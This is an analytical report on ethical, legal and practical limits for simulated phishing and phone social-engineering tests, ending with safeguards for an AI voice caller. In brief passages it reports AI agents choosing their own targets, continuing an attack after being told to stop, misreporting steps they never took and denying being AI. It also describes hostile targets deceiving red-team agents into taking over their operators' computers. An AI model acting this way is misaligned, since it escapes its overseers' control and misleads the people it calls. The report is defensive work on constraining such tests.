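AISI did not intend its agent to deceive anyone, but many companies deliberately deceive their own staff several times a year, and usually justify it as teaching. In the most common form, called embedded training, an employee who clicks the link in a fake phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake. If employees learn from this, the benefit may justify some embarrassment. Several large studies have measured how much they learn.

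### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The trial randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. Between January and October 2023, it ran eight monthly campaigns using ten different emails, and each employee received one email per campaign. In the control group, clicking the link in an email led only to an error page. In the other four groups, it led to training, which was either a page of text or interactive questions, and either general or adapted to the email the person had just fallen for.

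Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The organisation's separate annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those overdue to repeat it.

One likely reason is that few employees read the training. More than half of sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the content may have helped, because completing a page of text brought no such benefit. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the employees who finished the interactive version may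 already have been more careful.

Embedded training also misses most of the people who need it. Only those who click get a lesson, typically about 10% of recipients each time, yet 56% of employees clicked at least once over the eight months. By rough arithmetic, that share would have been about 65% if everyone had been equally likely to click. Clicking was spread across much of the workforce, so a company could not solve the problem by retraining a few careless people.

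### Other studies of training

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier experiment that followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, found that embedded training could make people more susceptible to phishing. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found some benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists rather than to the training material, which employees rarely read. A company could send that reminder without deceiving anyone.

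Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, after any training they were given. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the study can't rule out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. An earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, covered about 4,000 employees and attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training. In the full study, the reporting rates were 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any training.

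A stricter programme had the most encouraging result. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of roughly monthly test emails, in which employees who did something unsafe had to finish a short training session before returning to work. Unsafe actions fell by about half among more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). Compulsory training may work better than a training page people can close. But the researchers measured the fall against January, and no employee saw the same email twice, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. Employees may also have learned to expect a test every month.

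The content of the training page may matter more than whether employees have to read it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers still estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click itself. Pages that explained the email's emotional pull or urged people to report such messages largely removed the increase, while pages that marked up the warning signs made it slightly larger.

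None of these studies used phone calls, and the university's data end in February 2020, before AI could write convincing phishing messages. Studies of AI-written messages mostly don't measure training. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a test inside a large educational organisation, AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones, of which 10% drew a click and 4% led someone to enter data. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace detail an AI-written message contained, but it asked participants what they would do and did not observe them at work. The ViKing trial, in which warnings reduced disclosure to an AI caller, is still the closest evidence on preparing people for AI phone calls, but its participants were volunteers playing a role.

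### Why a click rate is a poor measure

Companies often judge their staff and their training by the share of people who click on a simulated phishing email. In San Diego, that share depended far more on which email people received than on the training.

| Subject of the email | Clicks without training | Clicks with training (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
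| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

A security manager who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could report a drop of more than 90% in the click rate, even if nobody had learned anything. Rozema and Davis note that a company with a target click rate of about 2% can meet it by choosing emails that are easy to recognize as phishing. They rated the difficulty of their own emails with the Phish Scale, a NIST method based on how many warning signs a message contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Easy emails had a click rate of 7.0% and hard ones 15.0%. A click rate means little unless the company also reports how difficult the emails were, and it shows the effect of training only if an untrained group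 receives the same emails.

A click is also an unreliable sign of danger. Security software sometimes opens links automatically, and Ho and colleagues had to remove clicks by Microsoft's scanner from their data. A person who clicks may still not give away a password. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, they submitted them only 3.0% of the time.

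A click rate also leaves out employees' reports. It ranks someone who clicks and then alerts the security team within a minute below someone who deletes the email and tells nobody. Lain and colleagues found that a large company can use employees' reports to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of work. In Rozema and Davis's study, half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes, and the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 emails that drew both. The security team could have blocked those 9 before anyone clicked, but typically had only about half an hour to do so.

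For a simulated phone call, the equivalent measures are whether the employee called back on a known number, whether they followed the identity procedure, and how soon they told someone about the call. An employee who chats with the caller for ten minutes and then insists on calling back has done what the company needs.

### GoDaddy's holiday bonus

On 14 December 2020, GoDaddy, an American company that registers and hosts websites, tested its employees with a simulated phishing email that thanked them for a record year. The email promised a one-time $650 bonus in place of the usual holiday party and asked them to fill in their details by that Friday, according to The Copper Courier, the Arizona news site that broke the story. The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* reports that the company had already told staff there would be no bonus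 that year.

Two days later, the company's chief security officer wrote to about 500 people who had responded, telling them they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake a training course, according to i4cp, a human-resources research firm. The story became public just before Christmas and caused outrage on Twitter, where some users threatened to take their websites elsewhere, according to Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus*. GoDaddy apologised. In a statement carried by NDTV, it acknowledged that some employees were upset and found the test insensitive. It defended the email as an imitation of real attacks but said it needed to "be more sensitive to our employees".

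The defence has some merit, since a criminal could well promise a bonus in December. But the Copper Courier reports that the email came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain. That made it a flawed test, because an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong. The company's technical staff are responsible for keeping outsiders from sending mail under its name. Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy’s Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* argues more broadly that a company shouldn't expect ordinary employees to deal with every threat. It also criticises the email's implied threat that anyone who missed the deadline would lose the money.

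The 500 failures are weak evidence of how vulnerable GoDaddy was, because reports differ on whether the email went to hundreds of employees or to all of them. No one published a measure of staff morale before and after the test, so the evidence of harm is the employees' anger and the company's apology. Still, the employees who responded had lost a bonus twice, and the second time their employer had raised their hopes to catch them out.

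### Which tests employees accept

Security staff may misjudge how such tests feel to others. The security researchers Tarah Wheeler and Roy Iversen raised the question of morale in a 2019 talk, *Équipe Rouge*, then surveyed more than 500 workers. According to ITPro's *Ethics of red team security testing questioned in new report*, they asked whether tests were morally acceptable, including phishing emails, threatening messages, bribery and planting files on an employee's device.

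Employees in fields such as human resources and law were nine times as likely as security staff to object to receiving a phishing email, four times as likely to object to testers targeting a receptionist to get into a building, and three times as likely to object to testers impersonating important people. ITPro gives these ratios without the underlying percentages. "Nine times" could mean 9% against 1%, with nearly everybody accepting phishing tests, or 90% against 10%, with most non-technical staff rejecting them.

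Respondents also judged a test more harshly when they imagined being its target. ITPro reports that they were about four and a half times more likely to object, while Wheeler and Iversen write that people were 450% more likely to accept running a test on others. Those statements are not equivalent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is plausible, and it applied even to security professionals. Testers also told Wheeler and Iversen that executives sometimes exclude themselves from a test to avoid the disruption. Employers could therefore ask managers to accept a pretext in their own inbox before approving it for staff.

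### The case for deceiving staff, and against it

Testers argue that an exercise has to resemble what criminals do. Social-Engineer's *The social engineering code of ethics* describes a hypothetical employee with unexpected medical bills who gets a false promise of a $200 bonus. Some would call the test fair, because an attacker wouldn't care about the bills. Doppel, which sells protection against social engineering, recommends live simulated calls so that employees experience the pressure of a real attack. If employees agreed to a particular call in advance, they would be on their guard, so the company would learn little about how they respond on an ordinary working day.

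InGuardians, itself a testing firm, replies that realism is only a means of making the organisation more secure. A promise that the company won't keep can create distrust, or even hostility, between staff and the security team. Employees who resent that team have less reason to call when something seems wrong.

Staff also can't really refuse. At the firm studied by Rozema and Davis, new employees learn that phishing simulations are a condition of employment. In *The Need for Ethics When Researching Social Engineering*, Zeltser observes that permission is often all that separates a security assessment from an attack. When employees are tested, the employer gives that permission, and the deceived employee has given at most a general agreement on the first day of work.

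Employees who fall for a simulated attack can then be blamed for it. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), an essay by a security practitioner, describes employees who clicked and were formally reprimanded, lost privileges or, in one case, were criticised in front of the whole company. It also describes testers who threatened support staff, and one who followed an employee home so often that she thought she had a stalker and called the police. The essay estimates that half of such tests involve questionable behaviour, but this is one person's impression, and it concedes that the true share might be 5% or 10%. Employees do have reason to fear punishment. In a survey by the security company Arctic Wolf, 77% of security leaders said they would fire staff who fell for phishing, according to ITPro's *77% of security leaders say they'd fire staff who fall for phishing*.

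Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees who had recently received a simulated email welcomed the chance to practise. The interviews were voluntary, though, so people who were less annoyed by the exercise may have been more likely to take part. Ho and colleagues also cite other studies that found stress and fatigue.

Mouton, Malan and Venter, in *Social Engineering from a Normative Ethics Perspective*, explain the disagreement through two moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its consequences for everyone, can accept deceptive research if the benefit to society outweighs the harm to participants. Someone who judges by duties objects that the participants never agreed to be misled. The utilitarian argument depends on that benefit, and for embedded training the best evidence suggests it is 1.7 points, which is a weak reason to deceive 20,000 people every month. The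 case is stronger for a test that might reveal in a single call a fault the company can fix, such as a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who knows the account holder's date of birth.

### Ways to reduce the harm

The easiest improvement is to tell employees in advance that they may be tested. Erich Kron, a security awareness specialist quoted in Information Security Buzz's *Experts On Study Finds Red Teams OK To Push Ethical Limits* (2020), recommends doing this without saying when or how, and explaining that the aim is not to get anyone into trouble. The San Diego trial suggests that this wouldn't spoil the results, since more than half of the employees there clicked even though they knew that the organisation ran phishing simulations. Advance notice removes some of the surprise and gives people a chance to object beforehand, though it isn't the same as consent.

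A company can also ban some pretexts. Rozema and Davis left out stories likely to cause great distress, such as a family emergency, and Social-Engineer promotes a code of ethics that rules out emotionally damaging or demoralising ones. Testers lose some realism, but a test can be difficult without being cruel. In San Diego, an email about the dress code fooled more than a quarter of its recipients. Kron treats bribery as a separate problem, because an employee who accepts a bribe has knowingly done something that may be a crime, whereas a person who clicks a link has made a mistake.

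Whether the report should name the employees who failed is more contested. Mouton and colleagues conclude that both utilitarian and duty-based ethics allow it, the first because the organisation benefits and the second because the tester owes the client a full account. The duty-based argument is weak, since a tester can agree from the start to deliver a report without names. The utilitarian argument assumes that managers will use the names well, which the paper's own example casts doubt on. A receptionist lets a visitor plug into the network, which no rule forbids, and the company needs a new rule far more than her name. Even if the report omits names, training software can send a lesson to the person who clicked without telling their manager. UC San Diego Health also assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

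A person should debrief employees soon after a simulated attack. Mouton and colleagues recommend a one-to-one conversation in which the researcher explains that falling for such tricks is a normal human reaction. UC San Diego Health offered no debriefing beyond the training page, and GoDaddy's employees waited two days for an email telling them they had failed. After a simulated call, the tester can explain immediately, so the employee doesn't spend the evening worrying. Employees who resisted deserve an explanation too, since they may have gone to some trouble to report the call.

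*Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting* (Archibald and Renaud, 2019) combines several such measures in a framework for small and medium-sized companies. The framework prepares employees before testing them and helps them afterwards.

Testers can answer some questions without deceiving staff. The 2017 essay suggests that one employee secretly agree to play the victim and give the testers a working login. The testers then act as if they had stolen it, and after, say, a day, the employee reports a suspected phishing attack. The company learns how fast it detects and contains an intruder, and nobody can blame the employee. A help desk can run a similar test by asking its agents to follow the reset procedure while someone they know is a tester looks for a way through it. Hoxhunt's *Your Voice is Your Defense* describes AI voice agents that play the attacker in a training session, so that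 employees can practice in conversation.

The best reason to run an unannounced test is to find out whether a tired agent would follow the procedure on a busy afternoon, which these exercises can't show. A company that has already fixed the faults it can find openly will need fewer unannounced tests.

### What a long AI conversation adds

A phishing email takes up a few seconds of an employee's attention, and everyone gets the same text. An AI system can make up a different story for each person and keep talking to them for days, which makes each of the harms above worse.

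A simulated attack needs personal information about employees to be convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used AI to write emails from people's public social media data. Participants rated these emails as realistic and found them less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicion it aroused. An employer that copied this method would be searching its employees' social media for their friends, hobbies and worries. In a conversation, an employee who trusts the other party may also reveal new private information, such as an illness or a complaint about a manager. The employer would then have a record of something the employee told a supposed friend.

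People can become attached to a friend an AI has invented. In the week-long study by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner. Those volunteers had signed up for research, but employees in a simulated attack have not. An employee who learns that a sympathetic new colleague was a program run by the security department is harmed more than one who clicked on a fake traffic ticket. A short debriefing may not repair that harm, and few companies could learn enough from such a test to justify it.

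Cost used to limit how many people a tester could deceive by phone, but AI calls are cheap enough for a company to test its whole workforce. If it called 10,000 employees, badly upsetting only 1% of them would mean upsetting 100 people. Debriefing all 10,000 for ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of one person's work, and would cost far more than the calls. The company doesn't need to call everyone to estimate how many employees would fail the test. If the rate is about 10%, a random sample of 400 would measure it to within roughly three percentage points, and one person could debrief all 400 in less than two working weeks.

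## Authorisation and limits for simulated attacks on people

An employer can agree to have its own staff deceived, but a test often involves people and property outside the employer's control. In September 2019, two testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, were jailed in Iowa because of a dispute about this. They worked for Coalfire, which later tried a cloned voice on the staff of Albert Invent. Their client, the Iowa Judicial Branch, runs the state's courts and wanted to know whether it was protecting its sensitive data.

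### The arrest in Dallas County

The two men went to the Dallas County courthouse after midnight on 11 September. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) relays their account that they found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and reopened it with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police, as their procedure required. They gave the deputies a letter listing state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies reached some of these employees and seemed satisfied. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), officers then told the testers they were free to go.

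Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them arrested. He thought using a tool on the door broke their contract's ban on forcing doors open. He also accused them of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One person named in the letter had not answered the deputies' calls, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The arrested men spent nearly 24 hours in custody and faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools.

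The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff, use false pretences to get into buildings, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. It also allowed lockpicking, which court officials said they had expected only in areas holding data, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of a hearing on the case.

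The two sides disagree about whether the testers were allowed to work after hours. The contract required the courts' approval for tests outside 6 am to 6 pm, and the officials knew of no request for it. De Mercurio and Wynn write that the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm investigating for the courts found the contract ambiguous on this point and found no deception or ill intent by either party.

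Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). The settlement isn't a court ruling, so it left open whether the state courts could authorise anyone to enter that building at night. De Mercurio and Wynn say it confirms that their work was authorised, and the sum suggests that the defendants saw a real risk of losing.

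### A client can authorise only what it controls

The Judicial Branch used the courthouse, but the county sheriff was responsible for its security, and county offices unrelated to the courts shared the building. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test. The law firm thought the courts could probably manage security in their courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but found it unclear whether their authority went further. It concluded that the greatest problem was the failure to consider the counties.

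Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known that the state owned some things and the county owned others. Court officials told the Senate that they had explained to Coalfire under an earlier contract, in 2015, that they did not control the courthouses, but that they might not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract, and the courts' lawyers never reviewed it. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management, and said testers have a duty to teach clients about such pitfalls.

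A signed contract therefore protects a tester only for actions the client has the right to authorise. A telephone tester can exceed that limit without noticing. Suppose the freight company from the earlier example pays a supplier to run its help desk. The company can authorise an attempt to reset one of its own accounts, but the agents who answer the phone work for the supplier, so the supplier has to agree as well. The company also has no right to authorise a test of an employee's private email account, or of a customer who is copied into a message.

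After the arrests, Iowa's chief justice banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours. He also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and told administrators to consult sheriffs. Contracts must now state precisely what testers may and may not do, according to Raccoon Valley Radio. De Mercurio and Wynn argue that the restrictions leave weaknesses undiscovered. They have a point about the ban on night tests, since burglars also break in at night and the two men say they got into every building they tried. Legal review, precise wording and a conversation with the sheriff would probably have prevented the dispute without the ban.

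### Regulated tests of European banks

The European Union has much more detailed rules for secret tests in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team engagements based on intelligence about a firm's likely attackers. Firms must do so at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards. It took effect on 8 July 2025, according to the National Law Review.

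The European Central Bank (ECB) also publishes guidance on how to run such a test in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The framework incorporates DORA's requirements, and firms outside finance can use it voluntarily. For the large banks the ECB supervises, only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU (ECB, 2025).

Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test. The bank doesn't tell the people who defend its systems, because it wants to learn how they respond. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible, but the team should include a senior executive or be able to reach one, and it must hear about any alarm the defenders raise. If the defenders start shutting down critical servers, or somebody files a police report, the team's leader should pause the test and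 deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible.

This arrangement addresses a weakness in the Iowa test. The courts had kept that test secret from the sheriff, which was reasonable if they wanted to see how his deputies would respond. But nobody who knew about it had authority he accepted. When a court employee asked him by phone to release the men, he refused.

The control team must assess the risks before the test and keep the assessment up to date. It considers, for example, how much confidential data the testers will see and whether they might leave a system damaged. The testers need relevant experience and must have no conflict of interest. The largest banks may not use their own staff as testers. A test manager from the supervising authority approves the plan and attends progress meetings at least once a week. The control team can halt the test at any time.

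The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together step by step in a replay exercise. In another session, called purple teaming, they discuss what else the attackers could have done and how the bank might have responded. The bank then has to write a plan for fixing what the test found that names the staff responsible and gives expected completion dates. Published accounts of voice-cloning tests almost entirely lack this last stage.

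Under TIBER-EU, social engineering is a normal part of a test, with a few firm limits. Contracts must forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. The test plan must list the permitted and forbidden techniques, set ethical boundaries for social engineering, and explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. The bank needs a legal analysis of any email, telephone or in-person ruse before testers use it. The binding standards, reproduced in Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 11 Testing phase* (2025), also require a written plan, on which the testers must consult the control team.

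Within these limits, the bank and its testers set the ethical boundaries. The contract terms alone would not rule out a false promise of a holiday bonus, like GoDaddy's, because it is not blackmail, a threat or a bribe. The framework is designed mainly to help the bank's defenders learn, and it has no separate procedure for debriefing an employee who gave a password to a caller.

The framework's main text does not mention AI, so it neither forbids an AI caller nor sets special conditions for one. One scenario in each test may use methods that no attacker has used yet. Testers probably wouldn't need that provision to use an AI caller, since criminals can already buy AI callers.

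Two of the general rules fit an AI caller badly. The framework requires testers to have experience and certificates, and a model has neither in any useful sense. It also expects testers to improvise when something blocks them, but to get approval for any change to the plan. An experienced human can usually tell when a new idea needs approval. A model that composes its own replies makes dozens of small choices in a call and cannot pause to ask about each one, so the plan has to state in advance which choices the model may make.

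### What the law already settles

Most testers work outside these banking rules and have to comply with general laws, which legislators wrote with telemarketers, eavesdroppers and employers in mind.

The law on recording depends on where the people on the call are. US federal law lets one party to a call record it without telling the other, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a similar wrong. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime. A company with staff in several places can either follow the strictest rule everywhere or find out where each employee will be at the time of the call.

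In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 also restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated and cloned voices. Except in emergencies, a caller needs the recipient's prior consent to use such a voice in a call to a mobile phone, even if the caller isn't selling anything. The message must also begin by identifying who is responsible for the call, which would defeat most pretexts. Someone who receives such a call without consenting can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so a caller who made 400 unlawful calls could face claims totalling $200,000 to $600,000.

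In the EU, an employer needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for using an employee's name, phone number, voice and answers. Consent rarely qualifies because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Employers usually rely instead on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against employees' interests. They may collect only the data needed for the test and must delete it afterwards. They must also tell staff how they use the data, but can do so in a general notice about security tests that doesn't give a date. If a test is likely to pose a high risk to employees, the employer must assess the test's impact before running it.

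The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people, such as AI callers, to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including a separate duty for systems already on the market to mark generated content, but not the duty to disclose that a system is an AI.

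The provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, or if the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

Anyone who uses AI to convincingly clone a real person's voice must also disclose that the audio is artificial. A similar exception applies to fighting crime, and the duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or fictional. Because the duty exists to protect the listener, the consent of the person imitated doesn't remove it.

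California's "B.O.T. Act" is much narrower. As enacted in 2018, it forbids using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a simulated call about a password reset has neither purpose.

### What the law leaves open

An AI caller has to turn the employee's speech into text before it can reply, and often uses another company's software to do so. It is unclear when this amounts to recording or eavesdropping, even if the tester keeps no audio. Courts applying California law have disagreed about whether an outside software company that processes a conversation is a tool of one party or a separate listener. Employers can avoid much of this uncertainty by having staff agree in writing, well before any test, that the company may record and process their work calls.

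It is also unclear who can consent to an artificial voice on a company mobile phone, because the employer may own the phone and pay for the line but the employee answers it. A further uncertainty is whether a human tester who speaks through voice-changing software is using an artificial voice. The Supreme Court added to the uncertainty in 2025 by holding that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act. Testers can reduce the risk by calling office lines, where the consent rule is generally less strict, although they may still have to identify the caller.

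Under the GDPR, the main open question is how much deception an employer's interest in security can justify. A short call to check the help desk's procedure is fairly easy to defend, but a week of friendly messages would be much harder. Employees may also have a collective say. In Germany, for instance, the works council that represents them has a right to take part in decisions about technology that monitors their behaviour.

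The most important uncertainty for European tests is whether the AI Act's exception for preventing crime covers them. A testing firm could argue that its calls help to prevent fraud, but the exception covers systems "authorised by law", and a contract with a client isn't a law. A bank has a somewhat better argument, since DORA obliges it to be tested, but the argument is still weak because the bank could comply without using an AI caller. Until a regulator or court decides otherwise, a European client should assume that the duty to disclose applies to its tests.

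### When an employee asks whether the caller is an AI

If testers don't specify whether a model should disclose that it is an AI when asked, the outcome will depend on the model, and models differ widely. AISI's *RealityTest* collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who typed or spoke what they would ask in various situations if they suspected they were dealing with an AI. It then put these questions to AI systems in realistic scenarios, including customer service and scams. In response to direct questions, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI at rates ranging from 8% to 92%, and six speech models at rates ranging from 10% to 57%.

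The model's instructions can override its usual behaviour. Adding one sentence that told the models never to say they were AI reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus fell from close to 90% to below 5%. Models were also less likely to disclose in scams than in customer service, even when their instructions did not mention disclosure. A simulated attack has much in common with a scam, so a test caller might well be less honest about being an AI than it usually is.

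Suppose 20 of 400 employees ask a test caller directly whether it is an AI. The speech model that most often disclosed that it was an AI did so 57% of the time. Even at that rate, about nine of the 20 would get a false or evasive answer that nobody had approved.

Instructing the AI caller to deny being an AI adds little information to the test, and in the EU it is probably unlawful. A criminal's caller would deny it, and the test would show whether suspicious employees give in after hearing the denial. But the client mainly needs to know whether employees follow the identity check, which they should do whatever the caller claims to be.

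A better rule is for the caller to tell the truth about being an AI but keep the rest of its cover story. It might pose as the company's automated IT assistant. The test would still be informative, because employees in the DEF CON contest cooperated with callers who had said they were bots.

Answering honestly when asked isn't quite enough. Only 31% of the people in AISI's study asked directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married or could join a video call, and the wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. A rule that depends on recognising the question will miss many people who want to know. The simplest solution is for the caller to say at the start that it is automated, which the AI Act requires anyway. If the client wants to know how staff respond to a caller who sounds like a colleague, a human tester can call in their own voice, which avoids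 this issue.

An employee may also ask whether the call is a security test. If the caller falsely denies it, the employee could call the police, but a true answer could reveal the test to everyone else. A human supervisor should take over when the employee asks, explain the situation and ask them to keep quiet until the test ends.

### Example rules for an AI caller

The freight company could adopt the following rules for a test of its help desk and office staff.

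| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Everyone who controls an account, building or phone line in the test signs the rules, and a lawyer reviews them | A dispute over authority, as in Iowa |
| The caller can dial only numbers on an approved list of employees who know that the company runs such tests | An AI that chooses its own targets, as AISI's agent did |
| The pretext may not involve threats, bribes, pay, health, family emergencies or the police, and the model may rephrase it but not replace it | Needless distress, and stories that nobody approved |
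| The caller may not contact or change the account of a customer, relative or supplier who has not agreed | Harm to outsiders, such as the customer whose phone number CyberCX's testers replaced |
| The caller asks only for actions on a harmless test account and never for a real password or private facts | A testing firm that holds working passwords or an employee's secrets |
| A trained person listens to every call and can end it instantly | A model that keeps pressing someone who is upset |
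| Software ends the call when certain conditions occur | A supervisor who is distracted or reacts too late |
| The testers log every call, action and change to the plan | Disagreement about what happened, and false reports by the AI |
| Two people with authority to stop the test are reachable throughout | Contacts who don't answer or don't know what they authorised, as in Iowa |

The list of numbers has to be in the phone system, where the model can't change it. A written instruction is weaker protection, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued an attack even after AISI's researchers told it not to. The caller also doesn't need general internet access. Isolating it protects the testers too, because a system that an offensive AI agent is testing can deceive the agent. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such agents and found that in 10 of them,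 a hostile target could use this deception to take over the operator's computer.

A fixed pretext may make the test a little less realistic without making the caller less capable. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that tried to move through a simulated company network. The agents completed more tasks with a plan written by experts than with the other approaches, but they failed often with every approach. They made no phone calls, so the comparison is only suggestive, but their frequent failures are a good reason to keep a person in control and record every step.

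Each supervisor should follow only one call at a time, because nobody can listen properly to two conversations. This prevents the AI from calling dozens of people at once, as a criminal would. The client can study the effect of simultaneous calls separately by estimating how fast a warning would spread. The listening time is modest, at about 33 hours for five-minute calls to a random sample of 400 employees.

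The software should end the call if the employee asks to stop, mentions a medical or safety emergency, starts to read out a real password, or passes the phone to someone else. It should also end the call at the time limit, or if the supervisor's connection fails, since the AI should never talk to anyone unsupervised. Software is poor at recognising distress, so the supervisor has to listen for it. A single polite refusal needn't end the call, since the company wants to know whether staff keep refusing when the caller persists, but the rules should limit how often the caller may ask again. Two attempts would be enough for most purposes.

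Whenever a call ends in this way, the supervisor should come on the line or ring back at once to explain.

Keeping full logs can conflict with recording laws and the limits on data. If employees have agreed to be recorded, the testers can keep the audio until the client accepts the report and then delete it. If they have not, the testers can keep only the caller's words, the times and the outcome. If an employee volunteers a password, the log should record the disclosure but not the password. The testers should also take the record of actions from the phone system and the test account, since AI agents sometimes report steps they never took.

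Both emergency contacts named in the letter should read the rules, confirm that they have the authority to stop the test, and answer a trial call the day before. They should also know whom to tell if an employee reports the simulated attack to the police. After the Iowa case, McAndrew expected Coalfire to insist on informing law enforcement before it tested public bodies.

Employees should be able to reach these contacts through the company's own switchboard or security desk, because a criminal can also claim that a call is only a test.
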